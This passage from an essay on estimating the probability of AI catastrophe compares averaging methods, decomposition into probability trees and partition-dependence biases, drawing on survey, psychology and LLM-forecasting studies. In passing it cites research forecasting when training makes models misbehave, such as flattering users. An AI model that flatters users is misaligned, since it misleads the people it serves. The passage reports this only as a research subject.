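Shared causes can also link the events themselves. *AI Survival Stories* describes four layers of safety, and a 50% chance of failure at each layer gives a 6.25% chance of destruction. Grossi (2025), in *What are the odds?*, points out that we would probably use AI to oversee AI, so if alignment fails, some methods of oversight fail with it. If half of the chance of successful oversight depended on aligned AI, the probability that oversight fails would rise from 50% to 75%, and the chance of destruction to 9.4%. If a further share depended on a successful ban on research, the chance of destruction would be 10.4%.

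Grossi's example shows that someone who enters 50% because she has no idea may be ignoring something she does know about how the steps are connected. It doesn't show an error in the formula, because the 50% for oversight was already supposed to be conditional on the earlier failures. The exact figures depend on dividing oversight into equally likely types, which is fairly arbitrary.

### A 1.6% risk from an 18.7% chain

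In *‘Dissolving’ AI Risk*, an entry in a 2022 essay contest, Bates examines how using ranges for the inputs affects the result of a long chain. The Future Fund, the charitable fund running the contest, had said that a risk as low as 3% would substantially change its priorities. Bates asked people interested in AI risk to estimate the probabilities of six steps adapted from Carlsmith's chain, assuming that artificial general intelligence is invented. Of the 42 respondents, 14 described themselves as at least marginally expert. Multiplying the average answers gave an 18.7% risk of catastrophe from an out-of-control AI.

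Bates then used a method that Anders Sandberg, Eric Drexler and Toby Ord had applied to the question of why we see no alien civilisations. For each of the six steps, a simulation picked one respondent's answer at random, so a single chain could combine answers from six people. It then multiplied the six answers together. It did this 5,000 times. Just over half of the chains gave a risk below 3%, while around 5% gave a risk of 50% or more. The geometric mean was 1.6%.

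Low answers have so much influence because the probabilities are multiplied, so high answers can't make up for them. Four steps at 60% and one at 10% give 1.3%. Bates concluded that the risk is more likely than not below 3%.

Most of the fall from 18.7% to 1.6% comes from the choice of average rather than from taking uncertainty into account. Bates had averaged the answers to each step by taking the geometric mean of the odds, which means averaging the log-odds and converting back to a probability. With ordinary arithmetic means, the six averages multiply to 9.7%, and the arithmetic mean of the 5,000 simulated risks is also about 9.7%. These two figures had to agree, apart from small differences due to chance and missing answers, because the simulation picked the answer to each step independently, and the average of a product of independent quantities equals the product of their averages.

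Sampling each step independently is doubtful because a person's answers may be correlated. One commenter imagined a forecaster who gives 10% to all six steps and another who gives 99% to all six. Multiplying each forecaster's answers gives totals of one in a million and 94%, which average 47%. If a simulation mixes their answers step by step, the average falls to 2.6%. Bates called correlation the biggest limitation of the essay and tested its effect by keeping each respondent's six answers together. The arithmetic mean rose from about 9.6% to 17.3%, and the geometric mean only from 1.6% to 2.3%.

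The geometric mean also depends heavily on a few very low answers. When Bates left out the lowest tenth of the estimates, the geometric mean rose to about 7%.

### Which average should we bet on?

Several readers objected that bets should be based on the arithmetic mean of the simulated risks. Suppose a coin toss decides whether we live in a world with a 1% chance of some event or one with a 49% chance. The arithmetic mean is 25%, and the geometric mean of the odds gives about 9%. One commenter considered a bet that pays $80 if the event happens and loses $20 if it doesn't. Someone who used the 9% would refuse the bet, but it would earn an average of $5 per round if it were repeated many times with a new coin toss each round.

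Bates replied that either average could be defended and only weakly preferred the geometric mean. The contest allowed entrants to use a different conception of probability, and Bates thought the distribution mattered more than any single number. In another reply, Bates compared the problem to buying a house with a 10% annual risk of fire. If a builder reveals that the risk is 50% in houses wired by a bad electrician and 1% in the others, the 10% is no longer much help, and the sensible response is to find out who wired the house.

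The readers were right about the bet, because if Bates's simulated chains are possible worlds, the law of total probability requires an arithmetic mean, as in any mixture tree. The 5% of worlds with a risk of at least 50% alone contribute at least 2.5 percentage points, so the total can't be 1.6%. A geometric mean of odds can be a good way to combine several people's forecasts of the same event, but that is a different task from averaging over possible worlds.

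Bates was right that a spread can matter even when the average stays the same, since it shows what further investigation might reveal. The house example works because the owner can check the wiring. But the survey asked each person for a single number per step, so the spread in Bates's simulations comes from disagreement between people. Two respondents can both say 50%, one because she thinks the outcome is a matter of luck and the other because she can't tell whether the problem is very easy or nearly impossible. Only the second expects to learn much from research, but the simulation uses the same number for both, so we can't use it to work out how likely we are to live in a low-risk world.

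Later work has handled the correlation better. *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* also uses beta distributions and Monte Carlo simulation, but takes all the inputs for each run from the same expert, which preserves the correlation when an expert is pessimistic about every step. It can also model a known shared cause, such as an attacker's skill, as a node that affects several steps. The model still leaves out some connections, such as the possibility that more attackers might try if success became more likely.

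### Should ignorance be a probability at all?

Lohn (2026) argues in *Beyond P(doom) for AI Risk* that point estimates and probability distributions both blur the difference between randomness and ignorance. Lohn describes a six-sided die of which we have seen three sides, one with a star and two blank. We might estimate a one-in-three chance of rolling a star. But the three unseen sides could all be blank or all have stars, so the chance could be as low as one in six or as high as four in six. Lohn calls these lower and upper figures Belief and Plausibility, and the gap between them represents ignorance.

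Two people who both say 25% could therefore mean different things. One might have strong evidence on both sides, with Belief and Plausibility both at 25%. The other might know almost nothing, with a Belief of 0.1% and a Plausibility of 99.7%. It would be useful to know which of these a public p(doom) represents.

Combining such figures from different experts is harder. Lohn considers two experts who are 15% and 20% certain of a catastrophe. If the rest of each expert's view is ignorance, their combined Belief is 32%. If they are instead 85% and 80% certain that no catastrophe will happen, one standard rule gives a combined Belief of 4.2%, and another gives 3% with a Plausibility of 32%. Lohn acknowledges that such large differences between rules are an important shortcoming, and recommends asking experts for the evidence for and against a catastrophe as well as its probability. A user can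 do this without changing her tree's arithmetic by noting beside each range what evidence would move her to either end.

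## Are estimates built from parts more accurate than direct ones?

Herrington's map requires nine numbers and a direct estimate requires only one, so the extra work is worthwhile only if it produces a better estimate. Psychologists have compared the two methods since the 1970s, mostly using questions whose answers can be found in an almanac. Breaking a question into parts, which they call decomposition, improved accuracy in some experiments and reduced it in others. The most encouraging result for mixture trees comes from a task with the same structure.

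### Averaging over a related event

In *Conditioned assessment of subjective probabilities*, Kleinmuntz, Fennema and Peecher (1996) ran two experiments in which graduate business students assessed 32 general-knowledge questions. They compared direct probabilities with "conditioned" ones, for which a student estimates the answer's probability with and without a related event, then weights the two estimates by how likely the event is. For example, a student unsure whether the Danube is longer than the Rhine might think it 70% likely that the Danube passes through more countries. If she thinks the Danube is 90% likely to be longer if it does and 50% likely if it doesn't, her conditioned answer is 0.7 × 90% + 0.3 × 50% = 78%.

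Kleinmuntz and colleagues had the students answer the questionnaire more than once to see how much their answers varied, and measured accuracy with a quadratic score like the Brier score. Conditioned answers were more reliable and more accurate than direct ones. The researchers think this is partly because random errors cancel when the formula averages several judgments, and partly because the average is often less extreme than a direct answer. For example, averaging gives 99% only if a student is nearly certain in both cases.

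The second benefit depends on people being overconfident. Suppose a student would have said 99% directly but gets 78% by conditioning. Conditioning raises her penalty from almost nothing to 0.05 if she is right, and lowers it from 0.98 to 0.61 if she is wrong. It lowers her penalty on average only if answers like this are wrong more than about 11.5% of the time.

### Estimating quantities

Experiments on quantities, such as populations or production figures, have had more mixed results. Hora, Dodd and Hora (1993) found that decomposition improved calibration for continuous quantities. But Henrion, Fischer and Mullin (1993), in *Divide and conquer*, found that it did not significantly improve calibration or accuracy. Their participants gave five points on a probability distribution for each of a set of almanac quantities. In one condition they estimated the quantity directly, in another they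 estimated parts that the experimenters had chosen, and in a third they chose the parts and the formula themselves.

Decomposition did change the direction of the errors. Direct estimates tended to be too low, and estimates built from parts tended to be too high. When participants estimated directly, the true value was often above a figure they had given it only a 1% chance of exceeding. When they estimated from parts, it was often below a figure they had given it only a 1% chance of falling below. People who chose their own parts did no better than people who used the experimenters' parts, which gives slight reason to doubt that drawing your own graph in Petillo's calculator will make you more accurate.

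In *Judgmental Decomposition* (1994), MacGregor and Armstrong suspected that estimating a quantity by multiplying its parts helps only when the number is large and unfamiliar. They recruited 280 people through a University of Oregon newspaper and randomly assigned them to estimate quantities either directly or from parts. The study used ten problems and measured accuracy by the error ratio, which is how many times too large or too small an answer was.

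Decomposition improved estimates for five of the six problems whose answers had seven or more digits. For the number of car accidents in the United States each year, the average error ratio fell from 93 to 1.9. But decomposition made estimates worse for three of the four problems with smaller answers. Direct estimates of annual immigration from Argentina were wrong by a factor of 4.9, and decomposed ones by a factor of 47. People disagreed about each part of that problem as much as about the total, so the parts were just as hard to estimate.

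MacGregor and Armstrong report a gain of about 20-fold on the six large problems. They got this figure by subtracting one error ratio from the other for each problem and taking the median. Dividing the ratios instead gives a median improvement of about fourfold, which is still large. They also warn that errors in the same direction multiply. For example, if two parts are each 20% too high, their product is 44% too high.

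These results apply more to chains than to mixture trees, because the participants multiplied their estimates of the parts. By this standard, most AI-risk estimates are uncertain but not extreme. People have trouble picturing a risk of one in 100 million, but 10% is a familiar number, so a user may gain little by building it from parts instead of estimating it directly.

In *I think Tetlock and cia might have already done some related work*, Niplav looked for evidence on forecasting yes-or-no events by multiplying probabilities, as AI-risk chains do, and found the evidence quite weak. The post quotes a 2006 review, according to which decomposition can reduce accuracy when the parts are more complex or less familiar than the whole, or when people tire from making so many judgments. A commenter added that being told to split a question makes people think for longer, so any improvement might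 come from the extra effort. A fair test would give the same amount of time to people who split the question and people who answer it directly.

### How random errors combine

Ravinder, Kleinmuntz and Dyer (1988), in *The Reliability of Subjective Probabilities Obtained Through Decomposition*, mathematically modeled the random errors in stated probabilities, meaning errors that would differ if the person answered again. They calculated the error of a combined estimate from the errors of its parts and compared it with the error of a direct estimate.

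For a single split in two, let w be the weight of the first branch and r₁ and r₂ the two branch risks. Let s_w, s₁ and s₂ be the standard deviations of their random errors, which measure how far a typical answer strays from the person's average answer. If the errors are independent, then:

variance of the calculated value = w²s₁² + (1 − w)²s₂² + (r₁ − r₂)²s_w² + s_w²(s₁² + s₂²)

The variance is the square of the standard deviation. The first two terms come from errors in the branch risks. These errors shrink because the tree multiplies each risk by a weight below 1. The third term comes from the error in the weight, which matters more when the branch risks are further apart. The last term comes from errors in a weight and a risk together, and is usually tiny.

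In the worked tree, the single-AI branch puts 80% weight on an internal model, and the risk is 21% with one and 5% without. If all three numbers have a standard deviation of five percentage points, the variance of the branch estimate is 0.0016 + 0.0001 + 0.000064 + 0.0000125, or about 0.00178, which gives a standard deviation of 4.2 points. A direct estimate of the branch with the same five-point error would be only slightly less precise.

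The table applies the formula to other splits, again with five-point errors in every input.

| Split | Weight of first branch | Branch risks | Error of the calculated value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Even split | 50% | 21% and 5% | 3.6 points |
| Internal model or not, as in the worked tree | 80% | 21% and 5% | 4.2 points |
| Very uneven split | 95% | 21% and 5% | 4.8 points |
| Expects the catastrophe or not, as in the worked tree | 25% | 60% and 8% | 4.7 points |
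| The same, but with a higher risk if it expects the catastrophe | 25% | 90% and 8% | 5.7 points |

An uneven split helps little because the result is nearly a copy of one estimate. The last row is worse than a direct estimate, because a five-point error in the weight moves the result by 4.1 points on its own. When all the errors are the same size, and leaving out the tiny last term, a split reduces random error only if:

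(r₁ − r₂)² < 2w(1 − w)

This is a problem for anyone designing a tree, because the most interesting splits separate very dangerous worlds from fairly safe ones. Such a split is still worth making if the user can estimate its weight well. She might find it easier to judge separately how likely an AI is to expect a catastrophe and how dangerous it would be than to judge both at once. Then her estimates of the parts have smaller errors than her estimate of the whole, and the condition above is too strict.

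Correlated errors remove much of the benefit. In the single-AI example, a correlation of 0.5 between the errors in the two branch risks raises the calculated value's error from 4.2 to 4.7 points. If the two errors always moved together, the calculated value's error would be 5.1 points, slightly worse than a direct estimate's. The formula also leaves out systematic error, such as underestimating every risk. In *Psychometric Investigations of Decomposition Methods in Subjective Probability Assessment*, Kleinmuntz proposed measuring systematic error separately from random error.

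### What a pin does to the error

Pinning a branch replaces an average of several judgments with a single one. In the worked tree, the single-AI branch's value is calculated from five inputs. If each input has an independent five-point error, the calculated value has an error of about 4.0 points, so a pin is more precise only if the user can judge the branch directly with a smaller error. The second split below the branch adds little precision, since one split alone reduced the error to 4.2 points. *Choosing the number of conditioning events in judgemental forecasting* (1997) studies how precision changes as forecasters distinguish more cases.

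The effect at the root is smaller because the branch covers only 42% of the worlds. Suppose the remaining inputs also have five-point errors, except the 2% risk in worlds where AI doesn't worsen the danger, which has a one-point error. The root's error is then about 2.1 points without the pin and 2.6 with the pin at 30%. Some of that increase comes from errors in the weights above the pin, which affect the root more once the user has raised the risk in the single-AI branch.

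The estimate at the root has an error of 2.1 points, compared with five for one direct estimate. But the tree uses nine judgments, and the average of nine independent direct estimates would have an error of 1.7 points. In practice, her direct estimates would not be independent, because she would remember her first answer and repeat it. Splitting the question may therefore help partly by preventing this repetition.

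### Language models that split questions

Researchers can run the same comparison on language models, using hundreds of questions that resolve within a few months. Bosse, Mühlbacher and colleagues (2026), in *Automating Forecasting Question Generation and Resolution for AI Evaluation*, used 500 questions about events in late 2025. An AI agent wrote three to five subquestions for each, and GPT-5 researched and forecast them. Gemini 3 Pro then made a final forecast with the subquestions, research and forecasts in its prompt. Its Brier score was 0.132, compared with 0.141 without the subquestions. When the researchers repeatedly resampled the questions, the version with subquestions scored better 94.4% of the time.

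The extra research may explain the gain, since the forecasts without subquestions used less material, which was gathered two days earlier. Gemini also estimated the final probability as a whole rather than calculating it from the subforecasts with a formula. So the experiment supports thinking about the parts before answering, but it doesn't test calculating the answer from them, as a probability tree does.

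Two components of the Brier score changed. Calibration error fell from 0.026 to 0.008, but the forecasts became slightly worse at separating the events that happened from those that didn't (0.083 against 0.091, where higher is better). This would fit with the subquestions making the forecasts less extreme, as conditioning did for the business students, though components estimated from 500 questions are noisy. An overall improvement this small would also be hard to detect in a test on people. Niplav suggested an experiment in which four forecasters would make 70 forecasts in under six hours, which would be far too few.

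Prompting a language model to break a question into parts internally doesn't seem to improve its forecasts. *Prompt Engineering Large Language Models' Forecasting Capabilities* (Schoenegger, Jones and colleagues, 2025) tested 38 prompts with four models on 100 questions, using the Brier score, where higher is worse. Compared with a plain request for a probability, a prompt to decompose the event raised the score by 0.007, and a prompt to make a Fermi estimate, which builds an answer from rough guesses about its parts, raised it by 0.008. Both differences could easily be chance. A prompt to use Bayesian reasoning raised the score by 0.030, which was statistically significant.

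All three prompts moved the forecasts further from 50%. The average distance was 13.4 percentage points with the plain request, 16.7 with decomposition, 17.2 with the Fermi estimate and 19.9 with Bayesian reasoning. Conditioning had made the business students' estimates less extreme, but their answers were averaged with a formula, whereas the models could combine the parts in any way.

In a second study, Schoenegger and colleagues tested a prompt written by expert forecasters that comes closer to a mixture tree. The model has to name two or three related statements, estimate the odds of the event if each is true, and then give final odds. This again made accuracy significantly worse, raising the Brier score by 0.023. The prompt doesn't require the odds if the statements are false, or the probability of the statements themselves, so the answer can't be calculated with the law of total probability.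 The models in both studies were from 2024, and current ones may respond differently.

Decomposition worked much better when past results determined how to combine the parts. In *Alignment Forecasting*, Chen, Lee and colleagues (2026) predicted whether training a model on certain data would cause a specific kind of misbehavior, such as flattering users. Their score is how often a forecaster gives a higher probability to a case where the problem appeared than to one where it didn't, so guessing scores 0.5. Leading language models scored between 0.48 and 0.65 when asked directly. A system that split the judgment into four parts scored 0.801 on models stronger than any it had learned from.

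The four parts were how common the type of misbehaviour was in earlier training runs, how strongly the data pushed towards it, how broadly the data pushed towards misbehaviour in general, and how often the model already misbehaved. Chen and colleagues weighted these parts using a regression fitted to outcomes from earlier runs with 12 weaker models. Someone filling in a tree for an existential catastrophe has no outcomes to fit a regression to, so they have to supply the weights themselves.

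### Does checking for coherence help?

Related questions can also show whether a forecaster's answers are consistent with each other. In *Consistency Checks for Language Model Forecasters*, Paleka, Sudhir and colleagues (2024) tested language models on ten consistency rules. Models that broke the product rule for conditional probabilities more badly also tended to have worse Brier scores, with correlations between 0.69 and 0.92 depending on the questions and the measure. For the law of total probability, the rule behind mixture trees, the correlations ranged from −0.11 to 0.77. Some of the stronger correlations may exist only because more capable models are both more consistent and more accurate.

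When Paleka and colleagues adjusted one model's forecasts to satisfy a rule, the forecasts became more consistent with that rule but not reliably more accurate. The adjustment used only the numbers, and it isn't possible to tell from those alone which forecast is wrong.

Forecasters' reasoning, as well as their numbers, can help correct their forecasts. In *Logically Consistent Accurate Forecasts*, Yuan, Alur and colleagues (2026) had GPT-5.1 forecast questions along with related ones, such as a question's opposite or a stricter version of it. They then trained a smaller model to revise the forecasts using both the numbers and the reasoning behind them. On almost 1,600 test questions, the Brier score improved by 9.3%, from 0.152 to 0.138, and violations of logical consistency fell by 82–90%.

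| Treatment of the original forecasts | Improvement in Brier score |
|---|---|
| Trained model that reads forecasts and reasoning | 9.3% |
| The same without the reasoning | 2.7% |
| Average of ten separate runs | 6.6% |
| Nearest consistent set | 2.8% |

Replacing the forecasts with the nearest consistent set removed every inconsistency but improved accuracy only slightly. Yuan and colleagues give the example of a forecaster who puts 40% on a candidate winning by at least one point and 50% on the same candidate winning by at least five. The nearest consistent answer is 45% for both. If the true probabilities are 40% and 30%, the correction makes the first forecast wrong, although it brings the pair closer to the truth overall. Averaging ten runs of the same question did more than twice as well as this correction, without using any related questions, which suggests that random error was a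 larger problem than inconsistency.

If the value a user pins for a branch differs from the value calculated from its leaves, the difference between 9.3% and 2.7% is a reason to compare the arguments for the two numbers before averaging them.

### From almanacs to AI risk

The formula for random error applies to any subject, so a mixture tree should make AI-risk estimates steadier as long as the user's errors are fairly independent, but it is much less clear that it makes them more accurate. Researchers can look up the answer to an almanac question, and people often know something about its parts. Someone who has never thought about national car accidents knows roughly how many people own cars. Few people have comparable knowledge of whether a dominant AI would have an internal model of a catastrophe, and many will find this a stranger question than whether AI is dangerous. According to the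 2006 review, decomposition can be expected to do harm in this situation.

Less extreme answers also may not be more accurate. LeCun's figure of less than 0.01% would be hard to reach with a mixture tree, because a single leaf with a weight of 5% and a risk of 1% contributes 0.05%, five times that limit. Yampolskiy would have the same difficulty with his very high estimate. If both are overconfident, as people often are on general-knowledge questions, the tree would improve their estimates. But a very low or very high probability can be correct, and pulling it towards the middle would then make it worse.

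A user can at least measure how consistent her estimates are without knowing whether a catastrophe happens. She could fill in the tree and estimate the single-AI branch directly, then do both again a few months later without looking at her old answers. If the direct estimate moves from 30% to 28% while the calculated value moves from 18% to 27%, the direct estimate is more consistent. It may still be less accurate, since a person who has settled on 30% out of habit will give the same answer every time.

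## Does the way a tree is divided change the answer?

The laws of probability let a user divide the worlds any way she likes. If she splits a branch in two, the probabilities of the parts should add up to that of the original branch. If she removes a branch, its probability should go to whichever branch now covers those worlds, and the final estimate should stay the same. But in experiments going back to the 1970s, people gave too little probability to possibilities that the tree didn't show and spread it too evenly over the ones it did. The design of a tree can therefore change someone's estimate even if her beliefs stay the same.

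### Missing branches

In the best-known experiment, reported in *Fault Trees* (1978, reprinted in 2012), Fischhoff, Slovic and Lichtenstein showed people trees of possible reasons why a car won't start. The trees had four to eight branches, such as a weak battery, a defective fuel system and "all other problems". One group of experienced mechanics saw seven main branches and estimated how many of 100 such cars had a problem under each. Another group saw the same tree with three of the branches removed. If the first group put 40 cars under those three branches, the second group should have put about 40 extra cars under "all other problems".

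Both the mechanics and the college students were "quite insensitive to what had been left out". Fischhoff and colleagues also found that a cause seemed more important when they presented it as two separate branches. Adding detail to the tree, or to some of its branches, had only small effects. Splitting a danger into two branches may therefore influence users more than describing it at greater length.

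Russo and Kolzow (1994), in *Where Is the Fault in Fault-Trees*, tested three explanations for why people overlook missing branches. The missing causes may not come to mind (availability), people may interpret the remaining branches broadly enough to include them (ambiguity), or people may trust that whoever drew the tree included everything important (credibility). Credibility is a particular worry with AI-risk tools, because a user may reasonably assume that AI safety researchers know which dangers to list.

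Herrington's map has no missing branches, but a user can still forget what a broad branch contains. For example, the branch "AI does not worsen the danger" includes worlds that might end in nuclear war, a pandemic or an asteroid impact.

Doctors make the same mistake with diagnoses. In *Probability Judgment in Medicine* (1995), Redelmeier, Koehler and colleagues described a young woman with abdominal pain to 59 hospital doctors at Stanford. Half of them gave probabilities for gastroenteritis, ectopic pregnancy and "none of the above". The others had a longer list that also named appendicitis, a kidney infection and pelvic inflammatory disease. "None of the above" on the short list covered everything the longer list added, so its probability should have matched the total for those items. Doctors with the short list gave it 50%, while those with the long list gave the corresponding items 69%.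 The probability of gastroenteritis fell from 31% to 16% just because the list named more alternatives.

Such differences can change what people do. In another of the experiments, 148 medical students read about a patient with a fever and a headache. 20% recommended a brain scan when the description mentioned only sinusitis as a possible diagnosis, compared with 32% when it also mentioned several more serious conditions.

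### Describing a danger in parts

Tversky and Koehler (1994), in *Support Theory*, explain these results by proposing that people assign probabilities to descriptions of events rather than to the events themselves. In their theory, the judged probability of a hypothesis H, as opposed to an alternative A, is:

judged probability of H = s(H) / (s(H) + s(A))

Here s(H) is the support for H, or how strong the evidence for it seems to the person judging. Describing H in parts, called unpacking, can raise s(H) by bringing forgotten possibilities to mind or making familiar ones more vivid. Unpacking the alternative, A, raises s(A) and so lowers the judged probability of H.

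Suppose, with invented numbers, that "an AI catastrophe" has a support of 1 and "no AI catastrophe" has a support of 4, which gives a 20% risk. If a questionnaire instead describes the catastrophe as "an AI takeover, an AI-designed virus, an accidental war or any other AI catastrophe", and this raises its support to 1.5, the risk rises to 27%. If the questionnaire keeps the original description of the catastrophe but lists several ways to avoid one, and this raises the support for "no AI catastrophe" to 5, the risk falls to 17%. The theory predicts the direction of both changes.

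This matters when comparing AI-risk models. Cappelen and colleagues ask about four ways to survive. Users of Herrington's map consider catastrophe in five kinds of world, and the map doesn't describe how people might prevent it. Support theory suggests that the survival stories will make people more optimistic than the map will. Comparing the totals wouldn't be enough to test this, because the two models also combine their numbers differently.

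The theory also predicts that people's probabilities will add up to about 100% when they judge two possibilities, and to more than 100% when they judge several separately. Redelmeier and colleagues gave 52 expert physicians in Tel Aviv a description of a man who had suffered a heart attack. Each physician estimated the probability of one of four outcomes, from dying in hospital to living more than ten years. The average answers were 14%, 26%, 55% and 69%, which add up to 164%. But when one group of medical students estimated the probability that he would survive his stay in hospital, and another the probability that he would die during it, the averages were 78% and 21%, which add up to 99%.

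Unpacking can also lower a probability estimate. Hadjichristidis, Sloman and Wisniewski (2001), in *Judging the Probability of Representative and Unrepresentative Unpackings*, tested 162 students with questions such as how likely it was that Sarah, a cheerful eight-year-old who loves her stuffed animals, hated some types of pets. Other versions of the question added a typical example ("tarantulas or some other types of pets") or an atypical one ("horses or some other types of pets"). Across all the questions, the average estimate was 56.2% with no example, 57.3% with a typical one and 44.6% with an atypical one. Merely having the atypical example in mind didn't lower estimates, as students who memorised a list containing "horses" before answering the plain question gave about the same answers as other students who were asked it.

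Hadjichristidis and colleagues think people picture typical cases when they judge how likely a category is, so naming an unlikely example makes the whole category seem less likely. This could easily happen with AI risk. Someone who reads "a missile-detection system that doesn't know what it is doing, or some other single AI" may estimate a lower risk than someone who reads only "a single AI", even though both phrases cover the same possibilities. A sceptic and a worrier could each choose examples that push readers towards their own view without saying anything false.

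### The pull towards equal shares

Support theory is about what a description brings to mind, but the number of cases on a list separately affects the probabilities people give. Fox and Clemen (2005), in *Subjective Probability Assessment in Decision Analysis*, suggest that people start by giving every case an equal probability and then adjust too little for what they know. This makes their probabilities depend on how the possibilities are divided, which is called partition dependence. Fox and Clemen found that the bias shrinks as people know more about the subject, but even top experts in decision analysis showed it. They also concluded that forgetfulness and ambiguous categories can't fully explain it.

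The doctors' answers for gastroenteritis fit this pattern closely. They averaged 31% on the list of three, where an equal share is 33%, and 16% on the list of six, where an equal share is 17%. Their other answers were further from equal shares, so they weren't simply dividing 100% by the length of the list.

The way cases are divided can affect an estimate even when nobody lists them. Fox and Rottenstreich showed in 2003 that the wording of a question can suggest a division. "Will Sunday be hotter than every other day next week?" suggests two cases, yes and no, while "Will the hottest day next week be Sunday?" suggests seven, one for each day. The questions mean the same thing, but people gave higher probabilities when the wording suggested two cases.

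In *Revisiting Partition Priming in judgment under uncertainty*, Ding and Feldman repeated several of these experiments with 603 Americans recruited online. The table gives the median answer for each wording.

| Event | Equal share if people think of a list | Median with yes/no wording | Median with list wording | Expected difference? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sunday is the hottest day of the week | 14% | 24% | 15% | Yes |
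| Michigan wins the scoring title in a seven-team league | 14% | 20% | 15% | On one of two tests |
| IBM rises more than the other 29 stocks in the Dow Jones index | 3% | 10% | 5% | No |
| The hottest day falls on a weekday | 71% | 60% | 71% | Yes |
| An applicant gets one of 10 jobs for 100 people | 10% | 70% | 50% | Yes |

For the weekday question, the list wording suggests a higher probability than the yes/no wording does. People gave higher answers with the list, as expected, so the list wording doesn't simply make them more cautious.

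Ding and Feldman call the replication mostly successful, but the effects were generally smaller than in 2003. For the weekday question, the difference between the groups fell from 0.87 to 0.48 standard deviations. The effect for the stock question did not replicate, perhaps because many people thought of all 30 stocks whichever wording they saw: about 41% of each group gave an answer between 0% and 8%. Nor did the effect replicate in an experiment where people chose between $10 for certain and $50 if IBM's shares rose the most that day. In the original version, which used General Motors, 23% took the gamble with the yes/no wording and 11% with the list wording. In the replication, the figures were 21% and 24%. The original experimenters had paid some participants according to their choices, and the replication did not, which may have made people think less carefully.

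Partition dependence seems real, but its size varies a lot from one question to another. Questions about AI catastrophe have some of the features that should make it larger, since people have no frequencies to go on and even experts know little about many of the branches.

### Equal shares on the map

To see how much this could matter for an AI-risk tree, suppose a user accepts the worked tree's five leaf risks but has no idea what the weights should be, so she gives equal shares to whatever cases she sees. On Herrington's map, she would divide the probability evenly at each of the four splits. If a different tool showed the same five leaves in a single list, she would give each 20%.

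| Leaf | Risk | Weight in the worked tree | Equal shares at each split | Equal shares in a list |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI does not worsen the danger | 2% | 40% | 50% | 20% |
| Danger from several AIs | 10% | 18% | 25% | 20% |
| Single AI with no internal model | 5% | 8.4% | 12.5% | 20% |
| Single AI that expects the catastrophe | 60% | 8.4% | 6.25% | 20% |
| Single AI with a model that doesn't expect it | 8% | 25.2% | 6.25% | 20% |
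| **Root** | | **10.1%** | **8.4%** | **17.0%** |

The list gives about twice the risk that the map does, although the worlds and their dangers are identical. Most of the difference comes from the weight of the AI that expects the catastrophe, which is 1/16 on the map and 1/5 in the list.

The order of the splits matters just as much. Suppose a designer first asked whether the danger comes from a single AI that expects the catastrophe, and then separated the other leaves in the order of the table. With equal shares at each split, the most dangerous leaf would have a weight of 1/2 and the root would be 32.6%. This tree would be legitimate, and someone who thinks misaligned superintelligence is the main danger might find it the most natural.

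These figures are an illustration. No known experiment on AI-risk trees shows the effect, and few people would ignore everything they believe about the weights, so a weaker pull towards equal shares is more realistic. Suppose the user believes the weights in the worked tree but moves each one 30% of the way towards an equal share. Her root estimate would be 9.9% on the map and 12.2% in the list, compared with 10.1% if she reported her beliefs accurately. The map's estimate is close partly by luck, because some of the errors in its weights cancel.

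The pull can cause larger errors when it affects the leaf risks. Each one is the answer to a yes/no question, so its equal share is 50%. If the user moves all five risks 30% of the way towards 50% and gets the weights right, the root more than doubles, from 10.1% to 22.1%. The errors don't cancel because the root is a weighted average of the leaf risks, and all but one of those in the worked tree are far below 50%. A user who starts from the map's reset values of 50% and adjusts too little will make this mistake, so blank fields would be a safer default.

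Checking that the probabilities add up to 100% won't reveal the problem. If the medical students had privately believed that the heart patient had a 90% chance of surviving his hospital stay and a 10% chance of dying, a 30% pull toward an even split would have produced answers of 78% and 22%, almost exactly what the two groups gave.

### Remedies

A user can compare the results of several trees. She might fill in the map, then list the five leaves and weight them again without looking at her first answers. If the two roots are close, the way she divided the worlds probably has little effect on the root. If they are 8% and 17%, she should find out which weights changed before believing either. The AI Safety Camp team had the material for such a comparison, since several members had drawn their own trees before the map existed, according to *are we locked into p(doom)*. Comparing the trees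 is more useful than averaging them, because they may all be biased in the same direction. For example, pulling the leaf risks 30% of the way towards 50% would inflate the root of every tree.

Adding an explicit "other" branch is a popular remedy, but the evidence for it is discouraging. People still gave too little probability to "all other problems" in the car tree and to "none of the above" in the short list of diagnoses. Thinking about what the branch contains seems to help more. Hill (2012), in *Cognition in the woods*, studied this with 32 people trained in planning searches for missing hikers and hunters. Planners divide a map into areas, give each a probability, and reserve some for the "rest of the world" in case the person has left the search area. According to Hill, failing to extend the search soon enough is the most common reason rescuers don't find someone in a reasonable time.

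Hill's planners all judged how likely it was that a fictional hunter had left the area. Half of them then considered five ways he could have got out, and the others considered five parts of the area where he could still be. The average probability that he had left rose from 19% to 22% among those who considered the exits, and fell from 16% to 14% among the others. The difference was statistically significant but small, and only 11 of the 32 raised their probability for the possibility they had just considered in detail. Experience didn't seem to prevent the effect. Before entering the risk for a broad branch, a user of an AI-risk tree could similarly list a few ways that it might lead to catastrophe and a few ways that it might not. Redelmeier and colleagues likewise advise doctors to break up broad categories and to compare possibilities described in similar detail.

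It is also possible to correct the numbers afterwards. Clemen and Ulu (2008), in *Interior Additivity and Subjective Probability Assessment of Continuous Variables*, model a stated probability as a mixture of what the person believes and an equal share. If k is the strength of the pull and n is the number of cases, this amounts to:

stated probability = (1 − k) × belief + k × (1/n)

If we know k, we can work back from the user's answer to her belief, and one way to estimate k is to ask the same question in two formats. Suppose she gives 11.9% to the AI that expects the catastrophe when it is one of five cases on a list, and 20.9% when the question is whether we live in such a world. The equal share is 20% for the list and 50% for the yes/no question. Dividing the nine-point difference in her answers by the 30-point difference in the equal shares gives a k of 0.3. Her belief is then (11.9%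 − 0.3 × 20%) / 0.7, or 8.4%. Clemen and Ulu report preliminary evidence that their method, which they designed for continuous quantities, reduces partition dependence.

The correction assumes that the pull is equally strong in both formats, but it may not be. Suleymanov (2025), in *Entropy Regularized Belief Reporting*, tested a related model on data from an experiment about coin flips. In this model, the probabilities people report are their true beliefs raised to a power λ, then scaled to add up to 1. People report their beliefs accurately when λ is 1 and give every outcome an equal share when λ is 0. A single value of λ fitted the data better overall than assuming no bias, but it fitted worse for some ways of dividing the outcomes. Suleymanov suggests that the pull varies because people are more confident about some divisions than others.

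The model still worked well when Suleymanov used one value of λ for every division into two cases, which is more encouraging for trees like Herrington's. If λ were 0.8 for a user of the map, her 25% for a split would represent a belief of about 20%. But nobody has measured λ for questions about AI, and an AI catastrophe is very different from a coin flip, so the corrected figures are best used to check how much the estimate might move.

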